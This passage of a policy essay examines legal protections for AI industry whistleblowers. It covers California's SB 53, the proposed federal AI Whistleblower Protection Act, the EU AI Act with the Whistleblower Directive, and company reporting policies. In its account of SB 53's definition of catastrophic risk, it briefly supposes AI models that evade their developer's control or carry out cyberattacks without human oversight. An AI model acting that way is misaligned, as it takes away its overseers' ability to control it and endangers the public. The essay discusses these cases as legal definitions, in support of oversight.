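An informal blacklist is easier to maintain when there are few employers, because it takes only a few hiring managers who prefer to avoid trouble. Rivalry between the employers protects dissenters now, but it could weaken. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, and four subscribers to AI services have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. A slowdown might well be good for safety, but it could also reduce demand for people like Coxon, who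 worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. This is a guess, since the slowdown is too recent to have shown up in hiring.

Secrecy also makes dissent riskier for AI researchers. In the law review article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal argues that companies use trade secrecy to keep outsiders from examining their algorithms. She describes Christopher Wylie, who exposed how Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook profiles, as one of the few technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI's phone checks in 2026 suggest that AI companies have become stricter about secrecy since then. An engineer at BART could describe a badly designed railway without revealing anything a competitor would pay for, but many of the facts that would make an AI researcher's warning convincing, such as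 how a model was trained, are also the company's most valuable secrets.

The nonprofits that might hire a dissenter often depend on the companies too. METR could not have investigated the Hugging Face break-in without OpenAI's cooperation. If METR hired someone whom OpenAI had publicly accused of mishandling secrets, it might worry that OpenAI would not invite it back. There is no public evidence that any evaluator has turned a dissenter away for this reason, though neither side would have much reason to announce it if one had.

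Dissenters who turn to independent research have a similar problem. They can study models that anyone may download, but only the companies can give them access to their newest unreleased models or enough computing power to train a comparable one. Boisjoly, by contrast, could work as a forensic engineer without Thiokol's permission.

Foreign researchers who lose their jobs may also lose the right to stay in the country. Someone in the United States on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. An American colleague with enough savings could spend a year looking for the right position. This risk could matter a great deal because AI companies employ many people from abroad, although it was not the deciding factor in any of the well-known cases.

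Retaliation might also reach a dissenter's family. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that in the San Francisco Bay Area both spouses often work in AI. Both could lose their careers, or one might stay silent to protect the other's job. Wigand's wife worked at a department store, where Brown & Williamson had no influence.

These arguments lack data. Researchers could ask recruiters whether they pass over known critics, and ask AI employees anonymously whether they have stayed silent and why, but nobody appears to have published a good study of either kind. Companies can easily say they welcome dissent, so their behavior is better evidence, and it is mixed. Anthropic hired a critic of its main competitor, which is easier than hiring one of its own critics. The OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter anonymously evidently expected some punishment.

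Each argument is probably right about different people. A well-known researcher with savings and American citizenship can expect to lose much less than Boisjoly or Wigand did, except in money. A contractor or a junior researcher on a visa might lose as much as the two men did, possibly without anyone outside the company noticing.

### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower law mostly protects people who report violations. California's general statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is typical. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it forbids employers to punish an employee for disclosing information if she has reasonable cause to believe it reveals a violation of law. The statute protects testimony to a public body on the same condition.

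Laws that protect employees for reporting illegal conduct work well for fraud. Billing the government for work nobody did is already illegal, so a court only has to ask whether the employee had good reason to think it was happening. These laws work badly when the danger comes from a new technology. A company that trains a model that could escape its control may be taking a terrible risk without breaking any rule, because nobody has written the rule yet. The employee who sees the danger first therefore has the least protection until lawmakers catch up.

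Sayidali and colleagues apply this to the Hugging Face break-in. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen it and warned a government body. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Among state laws, they single out New York's as an exception to the rule that only reports of legal violations are protected.

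Companies can reasonably object that "danger" is vague. AI researchers often disagree about risk, and a law that protected every disagreement could make it hard to dismiss a bad employee who had once emailed a concern. Courts would also have to judge technical predictions that experts dispute. These are good reasons to define the danger carefully, and federal agencies have worked under the "substantial and specific" standard for decades. Lawmakers in California, Washington and Brussels have each tried a different solution.

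| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU AI Act with the Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Bill in Congress | In force for AI Act breaches since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Employees who handle the risk of serious incidents | Employees; contractors too in the defense-bill version | Employees, contractors, trainees, applicants and former staff |
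| Which disclosures | Catastrophic danger, or a violation of SB 53 | Substantial and specific danger, or a violation of law | Breaches of the AI Act |
| To whom | Superiors, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Superiors and government | Employer, authorities and, in some cases, the public |
| Remedy | Damages, injunctions, legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Compensation, interim relief, immunity for breaking secrecy |

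### What SB 53 covers

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Three months earlier, Bommasani and colleagues had recommended clear whistleblower protections and a safe harbor for outside evaluators. The law provides some whistleblower protections but no safe harbor.

California's law applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or have started to. A company is "large" under the law if its yearly revenue also exceeds $500 million. As of 26 January 2026, LawAI counted only two companies publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large. More have probably passed it since, but a worried employee may not know whether her company has, because companies often keep the size of their training runs secret.

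SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety. A broad reading could cover everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one could cover only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophes. Courts may have to decide which reading is right, and an employee has to guess whether she is covered before she speaks.

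Covered employees may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if it results from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve a model that does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
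- carries out a cyberattack, or something like murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude a risk of exactly 50 deaths and a model that might kill hundreds of people in unconnected accidents. LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a human criminal also falls outside the definition, however large. New York's law, by comparison, can cover a significant danger to one person. An engineer can rarely calculate whether a new kind of failure would hurt 30 people or 300, and LawAI worries that this uncertainty will keep people quiet.

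SB 53 also narrows the gap by requiring large companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and by forbidding them to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that breaks its published safety promises therefore breaks the law, and any employee can report that under section 1102.5, whether or not she is "covered" and however many people might be hurt. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in could have had trouble showing a billion-dollar risk. They would have had a much simpler case if the company had promised better monitoring in its published framework.

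### Remedies, and who falls outside them

An employee who sues under SB 53 has the same favorable burden of proof as one who sues under Sarbanes-Oxley. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her lawyers' fees.

She can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could stop the retaliation while the case continues. In deciding whether to grant it, the judge has to consider the chilling effect on other employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An injunction might matter more than damages, given that Trevor Murray's suit against UBS lasted more than a decade.

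LawAI reports that California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation. That is 0.002% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large under SB 53, and other violations of the law carry penalties of up to $1 million each. Older laws did little without large penalties, so the fine alone will probably deter nobody, though a lawsuit might.

Late changes weakened the bill. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. LawAI considers the exclusion of contractors important because AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior. Winshell (2025) concluded in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened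 the safeguards critics wanted. "Illusion" is too strong, since even a narrow right to sue is better than none, but an employee who has only heard that California protects AI whistleblowers could easily overestimate her safety. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticizes the limits but praises the requirement that companies tell employees about their rights.

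SB 53 would have done little for the best-known AI dissenters. Korbak and Balesni were probably covered employees, but they got into trouble over contact with outsiders, which the law does not protect. Coxon built models rather than managing their risks, so he may not have been covered, and he published his warning on X. Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise never to criticize OpenAI. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from going to the authorities, but not contracts that stop them from going to a newspaper.

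The law also leaves a gap in protection for employees who report internally. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for covered employees, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she had "reasonable cause" for that belief, which is harder to show. An employee who used the channel as intended could therefore have no claim if she were identified and retaliated against.

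OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, the company asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. It is unclear whether OpenAI wanted stronger protection for employees in particular.

Congress might also replace the law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. If the override covered SB 53's employment provisions and Congress did not replace them, AI employees would have only the protections they had in 2025.

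### The bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Its main advantage over SB 53 is that it would protect warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. It would cover reports made inside the company or to the government, and employees would need only to reasonably believe they were right. Sayidali and colleagues call it the strongest proposal so far.

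The bill would also bar companies from requiring employees to agree in advance to arbitration, a private process that keeps disputes out of court and usually out of the news. This could help later dissenters as well as the one who sues, because they could learn from a public judgment how the company treats its critics.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the yearly defense bill. Congress almost always passes that bill eventually, so the amendment was the proposal's best chance of a vote. In July, Senate Democrats delayed the bill by blocking it in protest against the war with Iran, according to ABC News' *Senate Democrats block $1 trillion defense bill in protest over Iran war* (2026). A third proposal, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions.

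In early December, Congress was still debating what to put in the defense bill, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, December 2026). It is unclear whether the final version will include the whistleblower amendment.

Whistleblower protection has support in both parties, but it isn't anyone's top priority. ARI's coalition letter listed binding safety standards and independent audits among the minimum requirements for a federal AI law. It mentioned whistleblower protections only afterwards, among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". This is a little surprising, because the letter cited whistleblowers as a reason to act.

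None of the American laws or bills would clearly protect a researcher who goes straight to the public, so public dissent, as opposed to a confidential report, remains almost as risky for an AI researcher as it was for Wigand.

### Europe's broader protection

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law. From 2 August 2026, the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act itself. Because the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, an employee can report a company that fails to do so even if no one has been hurt yet.

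The directive covers far more people than SB 53. It protects contractors, trainees, job applicants and former employees, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI worries about couples in the Bay Area, where the directive does not apply. If an employee reports a breach and is then treated badly, the law presumes retaliation, and the employer has to show another justified reason.

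It also sometimes protects public disclosure. A person may go to the press if she has already told the authorities and they have not acted in time, usually within three months, or immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. In either case, if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, she isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement, a protection that would have helped Wigand.

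The directive probably would not have helped the dissenters at OpenAI and Anthropic, though. It works through the national laws of EU countries, so it is most useful to someone employed in Dublin or Paris, while most of the best-known AI companies do much of their research in California. It also covers only reports about breaches of law. Coxon complained that the whole race was reckless, and even the AI Act does not forbid that.

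In November 2025, the European Commission opened an online tool for anonymously reporting suspected breaches to its AI Office. Someone in California can use it, but anonymity may be her only real protection if her employer finds out about the report.

### Company policies, and who has used the protections

Some of the promises companies have made go further than the law. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety document, Anthropic let staff anonymously report violations of the policy. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. If Anthropic kept that promise, such an agreement could not have stopped Coxon from criticizing its safety record.

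In the same month, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. Under it, the company offers an anonymous hotline and promises not to retaliate against people who report problems in good faith. Google's code of conduct also forbids retaliation against workers who report possible violations.

Such promises are hard to enforce and mostly cover reports made through approved channels. They also can't settle a dispute like the one over OpenAI's 2026 dismissals, because the company itself decides what counts as retaliation. The White House accord commitments that Lau and colleagues list include internal controls, oversight teams and outside auditors, but none protects an employee who speaks up.

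Nobody outside the California government knows how often employees have used SB 53. The law exempts their reports from public-records requests, and it is unclear whether anyone has sued under it. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the reports the office has reviewed. A low number of reports could mean that employees are afraid to come forward or that there is little danger to report. It could also mean that few employees think the attorney general could do anything, since, as LawAI notes, the office has no clear mandate to intervene when something is dangerous but legal.
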